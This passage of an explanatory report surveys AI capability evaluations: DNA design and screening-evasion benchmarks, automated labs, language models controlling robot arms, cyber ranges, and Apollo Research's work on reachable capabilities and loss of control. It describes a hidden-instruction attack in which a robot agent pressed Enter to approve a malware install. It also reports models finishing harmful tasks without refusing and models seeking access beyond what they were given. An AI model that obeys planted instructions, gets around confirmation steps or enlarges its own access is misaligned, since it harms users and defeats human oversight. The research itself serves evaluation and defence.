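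An experiment can fail even when its code runs without errors. In real laboratory tests, ProtoPilot's workflows produced 15 of 16 intended DNA variants. Another workflow failed at two stages but succeeded after ProtoPilot revised the protocol.

### ABC-Bench and a real robot

Code that fails a check may be easy to fix if the model sees the error message. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark mainly from SecureBio, provides some evidence of this. Its three tasks are to design DNA fragments that will join into a given sequence, disguise fragments so that a DNA supplier's safety screening would not recognise them, and write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, ten times each, and compared them with biologists who had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming. The biologists had up to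 five hours per task and could not use AI.

| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 33% | 70–100% |
| Screening evasion | 22% | 39–78% (four models) |
| Robot program | 20% | 51–100% |

Three models refused every screening-evasion request and a fourth refused more than 90%, so those four models' scores on that task don't measure their ability. The models did best where published protocols and software documentation exist, and worst on screening evasion, which has no published method. This suggests that much of their success came from access to information.

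The comparison probably overstates the models' ability relative to the experts. The experts had to solve every task by writing code, and some of their mistakes were programming errors. Biologists would normally use a dedicated program to design fragments. The result therefore supports the claim that models can program laboratory equipment more strongly than the claim that they understand the biology better than the experts.

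Liu and colleagues then tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model webcam photographs of the robot's deck and the instructions from a commercial DNA-assembly kit, and told it which wells held which materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. The assistant loaded it, returned any error messages word for word, and ran the finished version unchanged. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA.

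The most common errors were wrong names for labware and wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model fixed them after receiving the error message once. It had done worse in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it did not always use the simulator to check its work, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant kept returning errors until none remained. If so, a person made the model noticeably more capable just by passing on error messages.

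Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a setup that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The experiment also used the control material that the manufacturer supplies for checking that the kit works. An attacker would have to start with less convenient materials and without a helper who knew how to set up the robot.

### AutoDNA

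AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates much more of the process. Its developers published it in *Nature* in November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier version. A user types a request, and several AI agents divide up the work. One plans the experiment, one searches the scientific literature, one checks which reagents are in stock, and one suggests improvements when results are poor. Another writes the code for the instruments, and the last schedules and runs that code, checks the results and reports back to the planning agent.

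The agent that writes the code first reads each instrument's technical documents and reduces them to a short list of services. For a machine that heats samples, the services are setting a temperature and starting a run. Wu and colleagues gave the agent the same task with and without these service descriptions. It wrote working code for robot arms, pipettes and measuring instruments when it had the descriptions, but only an outline that no machine could run when it didn't. Laboratory equipment is of little use to an AI system that lacks information about how to operate it.

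AutoDNA also corrects its own procedures. In a DNA-synthesis experiment, it raised the yield of each step from 93% to 98% over several rounds of changing the conditions and measuring the result. It then tried to speed up the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026) reports that, in the published version, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation that a clinical test had already identified. It also stored a sentence in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations.

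An experiment with 11,382 operations needs very reliable machinery. If each operation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the experiment, it would succeed only about 32% of the time ($0.9999^{11382}$). Better reasoning cannot make a pipette more precise, but it can help a system notice an error and recover from it.

The preprint describes the workflow as operating "without human intervention", but this applies only to the agents' part of the work. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and replenished supplies. They also dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and the preprint does not measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

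AutoDNA therefore requires expertise from the people who build the laboratory rather than from its user. A user with access to a finished laboratory could do without many of the bench skills that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. Someone without that access would have to build one, which is much harder than learning to use a pipette. Automation may also spread beyond DNA work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which AI agents control a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand.

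### Noticing what went wrong

An AI system can correct its mistakes only if it finds out about them. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston and asked it to improve a method of making proteins. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, software checked that each of the model's designs was physically possible before robots ran it, and the model then received the results. The protein yield rose by 27%.

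When the team made new reagents available to GPT-5, it included so many that it specified a negative volume of water. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and found a way to run the experiments anyway. A report that gave only the yield would leave out the technicians' contribution.

Errors in interpreting an experiment can last longer than errors in running it. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected their paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The robots had carried out the experiments, and the dispute was over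 what the measurements meant.

Perception may be a larger obstacle than reasoning. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on laboratory safety using pictures from a robot's cameras. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 got 91.5% right when it had to reason about a hazard but 69.3% when it had to see one. People scored 98.2% and 88.4%, respectively. A single safety score would not have shown that the model's weakness was in perception. Newer models probably see better.

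### What a simulated laboratory leaves out

In 2026 Sequitur Research used a simulation to test how much of a laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. In the system card that Turner quotes, OpenAI says the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment to check its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and nobody steered it once a run had started.

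The test therefore covers every step from plan to correction, which few others do. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility where the model could call on several sources of support. As in the novice trials, success would not show that an attacker could get into such a facility or equip one. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

A simulated experiment can also go wrong only in ways its designers programmed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists several ways real biology differs from its digital version, including contamination, mixed-up samples, conditions that drift over time, and silent failures. In a silent failure, a blocked pipette might draw air while the log records a normal transfer. A model that recovers well from simulated mistakes may have no way to detect such a failure.

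Simulation is safe, and evaluators can repeat it with one condition changed. For example, they could give the same model a poorly equipped laboratory, or remove the supporting resources, to measure how much its success depends on the facility.

### Language models controlling robots

Laboratory machines perform a fixed set of movements. A general-purpose robot arm could also open a lid, carry a tray between two instruments or perform other laboratory tasks that people now do. Until recently, language models were very bad at controlling such arms.

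*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which models moved a simulated arm directly, one movement at a time. The models completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a *pretrained policy*, a separate neural network already trained to turn instructions into movements. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model.

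Results since then have been much better. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot with six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for finishing part of a task. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, though they seldom completed a whole task. Among the record-setting models released from July to October 2026, the score doubled about every 54 days.

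That trend cannot continue for long on this test, because one more doubling would take the best score to about 96%. Leet and colleagues found that the models rarely got stuck and would almost certainly have finished more tasks if allowed more than 40 actions. They chose that limit because a slow robot is of little practical use, but an attacker might be willing to wait. They cite another study in which GPT-6 Astra could also write programs to control the arms. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, although each attempt took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

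More time does not help after a mistake that the robot can't undo. The stronger models usually failed because they knocked something off the table or shot the pen cap out of reach. With a dangerous material, such a mistake could end the project and injure the person running it. In another study that Leet and colleagues mention, researchers stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real arms after 33 trials because its commands kept damaging the hardware.

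The bowl-stacking task shows how reasoning and observation combine. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not the gripper was holding one. The stronger models lifted the bowl to check, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding. The five stronger models finished the task in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in at most 25%. All nine had the same arms and sensors, so the difference in results came from the models.

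Other tests keep the model the same and change how it controls the robot. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, using new scaffolding called AMP1, succeeded on 82.8% of attempts at all 120 manipulation tasks in *RoboLab*. With different scaffolding, the same model had succeeded 25.3% of the time on a subset of 30 tasks. The subset may have been harder than average, so the scaffolding may not account for the whole difference. *Embo-Harness* (2026) made a closer comparison on 20 RoboLab tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 20% of the time when it set the robot's joints one step at a time, and 40% when it planned eight steps at once.

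These models still struggle with harder tasks. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models completed none of 25 difficult simulated tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 32% of an easier set, and success rates were lower for robots with more joints. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the model was good at picking things up from a table but weaker with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 received five human demonstrations of each task but still had low success rates at folding a cloth and closing a lid. Laboratory work often requires precise contact and long sequences, so a high average score on household objects could overstate how well a model would do in a laboratory.

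The equipment an AI system needs to control a robot is becoming easier to get. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model on a single workstation to control a real robot arm in nine tasks with children's toys. No AI company can monitor or cut off a model that someone runs on their own computer.

### Robots and harmful instructions

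Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested whether models would cause harm with a robot arm. They used three threat models:

- A well-meaning user asks for something without realising that it is dangerous in that setting, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth.
- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a drawing of a hateful symbol.
- An outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for an innocent user, such as an email or a fake software update.

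One benchmark has 36 simulated tasks in five settings, including an office and a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra controlled a robot arm through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Between 72% and 94% of attempts ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation first.

No model refused a task, so the differences between these rates reflect how often each model finished what it started. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting, 75% at the middle one and 94% at the highest, with the same arm throughout. More reasoning made the agent more effective but no more careful. The number of tasks is small, however, and the rise from 72% to 75% amounts to a single task.

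One of the hidden-instruction tasks shows how a robot can get around a software restriction. Agent software normally has to ask the user before it installs a program. In this task, an email told the agent to press Enter on a real keyboard while an installation window for malicious software was open. The robot pressed the key, giving the confirmation that was supposed to come from a person. A list of the agent's software permissions would not have revealed that it could confirm the installation this way.

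Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm with GPT-6 Astra, which completed the harmful action every time. It poured water over a computer memory module and drew offensive pictures on a whiteboard. These harms are minor, and in some of the simulated attacks the agent only had to change a settings file, so the study is much better evidence about whether the models will take harmful actions than about whether they can carry out a complex physical attack.

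### A separate date for actuation

Suppose a model produces a workable laboratory plan half of the time. A novice who can carry out 40% of workable plans would succeed 20% of the time. If the model instead used an automated laboratory that can carry out 90% of workable plans, the success rate would be 45%. The model's reasoning and knowledge are the same in both cases, so a test of its written plans would give the same score.

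An assessment made at a model's release can become outdated even if nobody changes the model. Someone may write better scaffolding for it, describe an instrument in a form the model can use, or open an automated laboratory to customers. Developers who test a model only with the equipment available at its release will miss these changes. They would have to repeat the physical tests as the equipment improves, and date each result.

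Researchers can measure how much the model matters by testing several models on the same equipment, as Leet and colleagues did, and how much the equipment matters by testing one model with several kinds of equipment. They have begun to make the second comparison for robot arms, but not for dangerous biology, where they would have to use harmless substitutes.

Measuring actuation separately also shows who could restrict it. The operator of an automated laboratory can refuse an experiment even if the AI system involved uses an open-weight model that its developer cannot recall. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulator before running it, which can catch a missing step but not a harmful purpose. Turner argues that laboratories need to screen the proposed experiment itself, control who has access and record who authorised the work. Turner also argues that evaluators should test whether the screening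 catches prohibited experiments before they run.

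## Cyberattack tests and the access they start from

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack by planning, sending commands and reading the target's replies in text, so it doesn't need a novice or a robot to do physical work for it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes cyber conflict as "intrinsically digital", with a tight feedback loop between training an AI and using it. An agent can often tell within seconds whether an action it took on a computer worked.

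Reasoning, information and action are much cheaper to vary in cyberattack tests than in biology. Evaluators can give the model a map of the network or withhold it, start it with an ordinary user's password or an administrator's, and allow it thirty commands or thirty thousand. They can also restore the network to the same state before the next attempt. In biology, repeating the $1.9 million trial of laboratory novices with one condition changed would mean recruiting new people.

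Tests on simulated networks mostly leave out the parts of an attack that take place elsewhere. A thief who breaks into a bank's network still has to move the money somewhere, and many attacks depend on an employee opening a message.

### Single challenges and whole networks

Many cyber evaluations use *capture-the-flag* challenges. The model gets a small target with a weakness and has to find the flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes challenges used at Google DeepMind in which the model received a goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools. The model therefore started with the information that there was something to find and roughly where to look.

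A *cyber range* is a simulated network for testing attacks safely. A model tested there has to work out which machines matter, and what it finds on one machine may determine what it can do on the next. The security company Irregular argues in *CyScenarioBench* that isolated tasks miss the complexity, uncertainty and dependencies of a real attack.

Feedback and permission to retry can make a model much more likely to finish an attack, even if it is no better at any single step. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of individual steps, and an attack has 32 steps in a row. If the model gets one try at each step, it will finish the attack only about 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$). If it can see that a step has failed and try once more, with the same chance of success, it will finish about 92% of the time.

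Single challenges are also becoming too easy to tell the best models apart. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. The rate for avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%, and a range with nobody monitoring it cannot show this weakness.

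*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to build cyber ranges in bulk and vary what the model is told. It joins known software flaws into 287 attack chains, with an average of four versions of each. Models did better when they received more information about the task, and larger networks required more interactions. Models also had trouble extending an attack after the first break-in, which a test that ends at the break-in would miss. All the flaws are public, so a model may remember some of them from training. Each chain also follows a single path, whereas a real attacker can often go around an obstacle.

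### Three ranges and their starting conditions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for three ranges that differ in what the model starts with and what it has to find.

| Range | Given at the start | Left to discover | Actions available | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Initial access to a small company network | A 32-step route through about 20 machines | Explore, then take over the whole network | No active defenders or defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts |
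| Cooling Tower | Initial access to a small network | A 7-step route to industrial equipment | Attack a simulated industrial control system | None |
| Zero Energy | Starting access, plus extra access from a setup error | A route that nobody had planted | Run experiments, build and repair tools | Stronger security controls, but no active defenders |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

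The two ranges differ in length, layout and weaknesses as well as in equipment, so the lower score on Cooling Tower is not enough to conclude that industrial equipment is harder to attack than an office network. Cooling Tower is also a simulation. A real cooling system might have mechanical safety devices and operators who would notice something odd, so a model that can control the simulation's software might still be unable to damage a real system.

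In both of these older ranges, the model starts inside the network. A score on The Last Ones is therefore the chance of taking over the network *given* initial access. Someone estimating the risk to a real company would also need the chance that an attacker gets in.

Computing budget is another starting condition. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step corporate range and a 7-step industrial one. Each doubling of the computing budget added about the same number of completed steps. AISI saw no sign of a plateau, so a model that fails within one budget might have completed more steps with a larger one.

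### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weaknesses that its designers planted for the model to find. A model that succeeds shows it can find a planted route, but a real network may not have one. AISI built Zero Energy to remove this advantage. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no intentionally planted route. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

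Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The results are unlikely to be luck, because a model that solved the range 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. Both Astra models had a median cost of $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

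The models had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This makes it hard to attribute the result to memory alone. The models had probably learned a lot about the kinds of software involved, but they could not have memorized a route through this network, because even its designers had not planned one.

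AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary user could get from the models. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" cyber threshold, which OpenAI defines partly by novel attacks on hardened targets.

### What the extra access changes

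A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Let $g$ be the chance that an attacker obtains the access from which a test begins, and $c$ the chance of compromising the network from there. The chance of a successful attack is

$$P = g\,c.$$

The Zero Energy runs are strong evidence that $c$ is high for both Astra models when nobody is defending, but they do not measure $g$. If an attacker got the starting access only one time in ten, even a model that never failed afterwards would succeed only one time in ten.

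The models found and followed an unplanned route from where they started, and this finding holds regardless of how they came to start there. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if Sol had the same extra access. In that case, the access was not enough by itself, and the different result was due to something about the newer models.

The error makes it impossible to say whether Zero Energy would have withstood the attack if AISI had configured it as intended. The Astra models might have gained the missing access on their own in an hour, or they might have got stuck. The median cost of $168 also leaves out the cost of gaining that access.

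Real companies also make setup errors, so the faulty range may have been more realistic than the intended one. Some attackers also start with extra access because they buy stolen passwords or bribe employees. But this only means that $g$ is high for some networks, and anyone building a threat model still has to identify which ones.

In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. Evaluators who do not reset a target completely may credit the second model with the first one's work.

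AISI could measure the effect of the extra access by repeating the test on a corrected range. At the median cost, 12 more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000. AISI could also test all eight combinations of three conditions: whether the model has the extra access, whether it has a map of the network, and whether it can build its own tools. Running each combination 12 times would cost roughly $16,000 in model usage, less than 1% of what the trial with laboratory novices cost.

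### What active defenders would change

Adding human defenders would be harder, since they are expensive and would learn from one run to the next. It would probably affect the results more than any other change, because an attacker trying to avoid detection cannot experiment as freely.

If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, and always shut out an intruder they noticed, an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would escape notice about 45% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's about 11% of the time. Both models have a perfect success rate without defenders, so that rate doesn't reflect their difference in speed, which could matter a great deal in practice. The calculation assumes that both models are equally easy to notice in any given hour, which may be wrong if the faster one works more aggressively.

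Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been better protected than AISI's, or the model may have started with less access to them, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Evaluators can compare what they mean by "hardened" only if they describe the starting access and the defences in the same terms. RAND recommends that evaluators test models against active defenders as well as on isolated challenges and passive targets.

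### One cloud system tested in three ways

AISI has also tested models on its own cloud research platform. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. The assumed attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

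| Approach | Information | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code review | The platform's private code | None on the live system | Most reports of serious flaws, many of them wrong or exaggerated |
| Autonomous agent | What it could observe from inside | An ordinary researcher's access | Found a working five-step attack |
| Person working with a model | What both could observe, plus the person's judgement | Each action needed the person's approval | Found the same underlying mistake |

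The model that reviewed the code had information an outside attacker would seldom have, yet its findings were the least reliable. Some of the flaws it reported were deliberate design choices and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the system, but the model had not checked for either. Experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this approach took the most human time, although it was the easiest to set up.

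The agent could test an idea by trying it and found out at once if it failed, as with the lock whose lights show which digits are right. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data for less than £150 by combining five separate steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This comparison suggests that an attacker with a modest account may be more dangerous than one with a stolen copy of the code. But AISI was trying to fix its platform, and the approaches it used differed in their software and in how much a person helped, as well as in information and access. An obvious further test would give the same agent both the source code and the live system. If it found more flaws, or found the same one with fewer resources, the difference would show how much the code helps an attacker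 who can already act on the live system.

Unlike the ranges, the study also measured whether security systems detected the agent. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. The same attack, carried out with the same skill, could therefore go undetected in one company and set off alarms in another. AISI doesn't report whether a defender who saw those alarms could have stopped the attack in time.

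### Which stage of an attack AI makes cheaper

Defenders can't tell from a success rate on a cyber range where to spend their money. The 2025 framework from Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind is meant to help them decide by identifying which resource-intensive stage of an attack takes fewer resources with AI. It divides an attack into seven stages: researching the target, preparing tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing lasting access, remotely controlling the compromised machines, and achieving the final goal.

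If stage $i$ normally costs an attacker $c_i$, and AI reduces that cost to a fraction $f_i$ of what it was, the whole attack costs

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{7} f_i\, c_i.$$

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find and exploit an unknown flaw and $5,000 to install lasting access. A model that halves the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw saves $30,000, while one that installs lasting access for free saves only $5,000, even though it looks more impressive on a test of that skill. The framework therefore concentrates its tests on the expensive stages, or bottlenecks.

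Costs differ by type of attack, so the framework uses a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The DeepMind team chose seven types after examining more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks across more than 20 countries. It identified the bottlenecks from records of past incidents and experts' estimates of relative cost.

The team then ran 50 unpublished challenges on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, which solved 11. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-6 Astra showed the reverse pattern on Irregular's challenges, with perfect scores for exploiting flaws and a much lower one for evasion. The two sets of challenges differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason to keep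 checking which stage is the bottleneck.

The 2025 test also held the model back by limiting it to 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. Rodriguez and colleagues report that it often made small mistakes in its commands or repeated minor variations of a failed idea. More turns would have helped more with the mistakes than with the repetition, and running the test at two turn limits would have shown how much of the low score came from the limit on its actions.

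The framework's main weakness is how it converts test scores into attack costs. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for a stage might save an attacker almost nothing if a person has to check every attempt, or almost the whole cost of the stage if failed attempts have no consequences and the model can keep trying. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring time, reliability, the expertise a user needs and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. They accept that quantifying the costs of an attack is subjective.

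Knowing which stage is expensive also doesn't explain why it is. Finding an unknown flaw mostly takes skill, researching a company's staff takes information, and controlling thousands of machines takes infrastructure. A better model would help much more with finding the flaw than with controlling the machines. In this framework, the $168 for Zero Energy is the cost of model usage alone, for the stages after the models' starting point.

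### More flaws found and fixed

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. If finding flaws had been the main obstacle for attackers, making flaws easier to find should have led to many more attacks.

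Attacks could rise even if the average new flaw were no more useful to attackers than the average old one. If attackers exploited a steady 1% of all recorded flaws, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number they exploited from 500 to 1,000. Any rise could come late, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after its discovery. The number of flaws would also be a poor measure of the number of attacks, since criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of companies.

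Defenders can also use information about a newly found flaw. Martin (2026) reported in early November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Experts still had not observed a matching rise in exploitation. To use a flaw, an attacker needs a target that runs the affected software, has not installed the fix and is worth attacking.

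Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The total number of attacks may not have risen as fast, because some attackers may have switched to AI for what they were already doing. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would not normally have. The attackers had combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, which made them faster and more persistent at lower cost. A forecast based only on how well models find new flaws would have missed this rise.

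## When skill is used to gain information and access

In a cyber range test, evaluators choose the access a model starts with, and the model's task is to gain more. People also often use skill to get what they lack. The washing-machine owner who lacked the unusual screwdriver could buy one, borrow one, or persuade a neighbour to bring a toolbox. If skill can be used to get tools and facts this easily, measuring the three separately may seem pointless.

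### The argument premise by premise

This objection has four premises:

1. More information, money and permissions are useful for almost any goal.
2. A system with some access can often use it to get more, by buying equipment, hiring or persuading people, or breaking into computers.
3. A more skilled system can do this more often and at lower cost.
4. Whatever the system gains makes the next gain easier.

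It seems that a sufficiently skilled system would eventually gain any information or access it lacked, so a threat model would need to consider only its skill. In the general model of an agent, the observations and actions available at each step would depend on how well the agent had used its skill in earlier steps.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept a cautious version of the first premise. They write that extra resources and freedom of action can help a system pursue some other objective, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Whether an AI seeks power is a question of propensity, which matters much less when a person is misusing the system, because that person already wants the access.

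The second premise holds only if the model already has some resources or access. The humans in *That Alien Message* could not act until the aliens taught them to signal back. A model with a little money can buy computing time, but one with no money, no network connection and nobody reading its output has no way to gain more access.

The third premise is true of only some barriers. A good negotiator gets a better price from a shopkeeper but not from a vending machine. Skill may still help the negotiator find a different seller, if there is one.

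Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how hard it is to gain each new piece of information or access, and on whether anyone notices. An intruder who has stolen one password may find the next one easier to steal, but each theft also leaves evidence.

Even if all four premises are true, "sooner or later" doesn't specify how long the system would need. The access it lacks at the start affects both that time and how many people have a chance to stop it. If a plan requires three years of earning money, for example, other people have three years to discover it.

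### What a system can reach from where it is

Sharkey and colleagues, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, use the term *reachable* capabilities for what the objection describes. These go beyond a system's contextual capabilities because the system can use the affordances it has now to obtain others.

Suppose a small library uses a model to write notices. The model can use an office printer and send email, and someone asks it for a three-metre banner. It can prepare a file for a banner printer, so printing a banner is one of its absolute capabilities. The library has no banner printer, so printing a banner is not a contextual capability. But the banner is reachable, because the model can email a print shop for a quote, ask a librarian to approve the £40 and send the file.

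| Change at the library | Absolute | Contextual | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff connect a banner printer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff turn off the model's email | Yes | No | Only if a librarian places the order |
| Staff store the model on a disk and stop running it | Yes | No | No |
| Staff switch to a model that prepares files equally well but writes muddled emails | Yes | No | Perhaps not |

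Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can change without the other. For example, connecting a printer to a model changes only its affordances. Training a model on a fixed collection of text may greatly increase its absolute capabilities while it can still only predict more text.

Reachable capabilities do depend on skill. The model that writes muddled emails has the same printer, email account and librarian as the first model, but it may never get the banner. The objection is therefore right about what a system can reach, but it does not apply to what it can do now.

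Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* explains the reasoning behind the framework, which is that people have to act on the chain of causes leading to an AI system's effects on the world in order to control them. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances. They count the number of people a system interacts with as part of its affordances, so the recommendation also applies to releasing it to more people. They suggest releasing it first to trusted evaluators, who can estimate its absolute capabilities before it has many users.

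An auditor who follows this advice has to consider what each affordance could lead to as well as what it does directly. The library's model, for example, can use email to reach a print shop. But the category of reachable capabilities does not distinguish between easy and difficult routes. A £40 banner and a £40 million factory both count as reachable if some route to them exists, even if the route to the factory would take decades and almost certainly fail. A threat model also needs to include each route's cost, the time it would take and its chance of success.

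### Limits that people can set now

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, apply these ideas to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues would ideally judge the danger from a system's capabilities and propensities. But researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need (whether it must be able to copy itself, for example), which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and what level would be dangerous. Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss dangerous combinations of moderate ones.

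Stix and colleagues therefore recommend managing three things outside the model. The *deployment context* is what people use the system for and where. An army might use one system to transliterate old documents and another to help select targets, and a malfunction would do far more harm in the second. They would also limit the system's affordances and its *permissions*, meaning what it may do with those affordances. For example, a system connected to a social media site might have permission only to read posts.

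They advise listing everything each affordance would make possible before deciding how much to limit it. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

Restricting affordances and permissions is useful because people can do it without knowing how capable a model is. If the library turns off email, a model can't send any, however capable it is. The limits are less reliable against a model that can get someone to turn email back on. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems may persuade or compel people to grant more access, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody foresees. The restrictions therefore give more assurance about contextual capabilities than about reachable ones.

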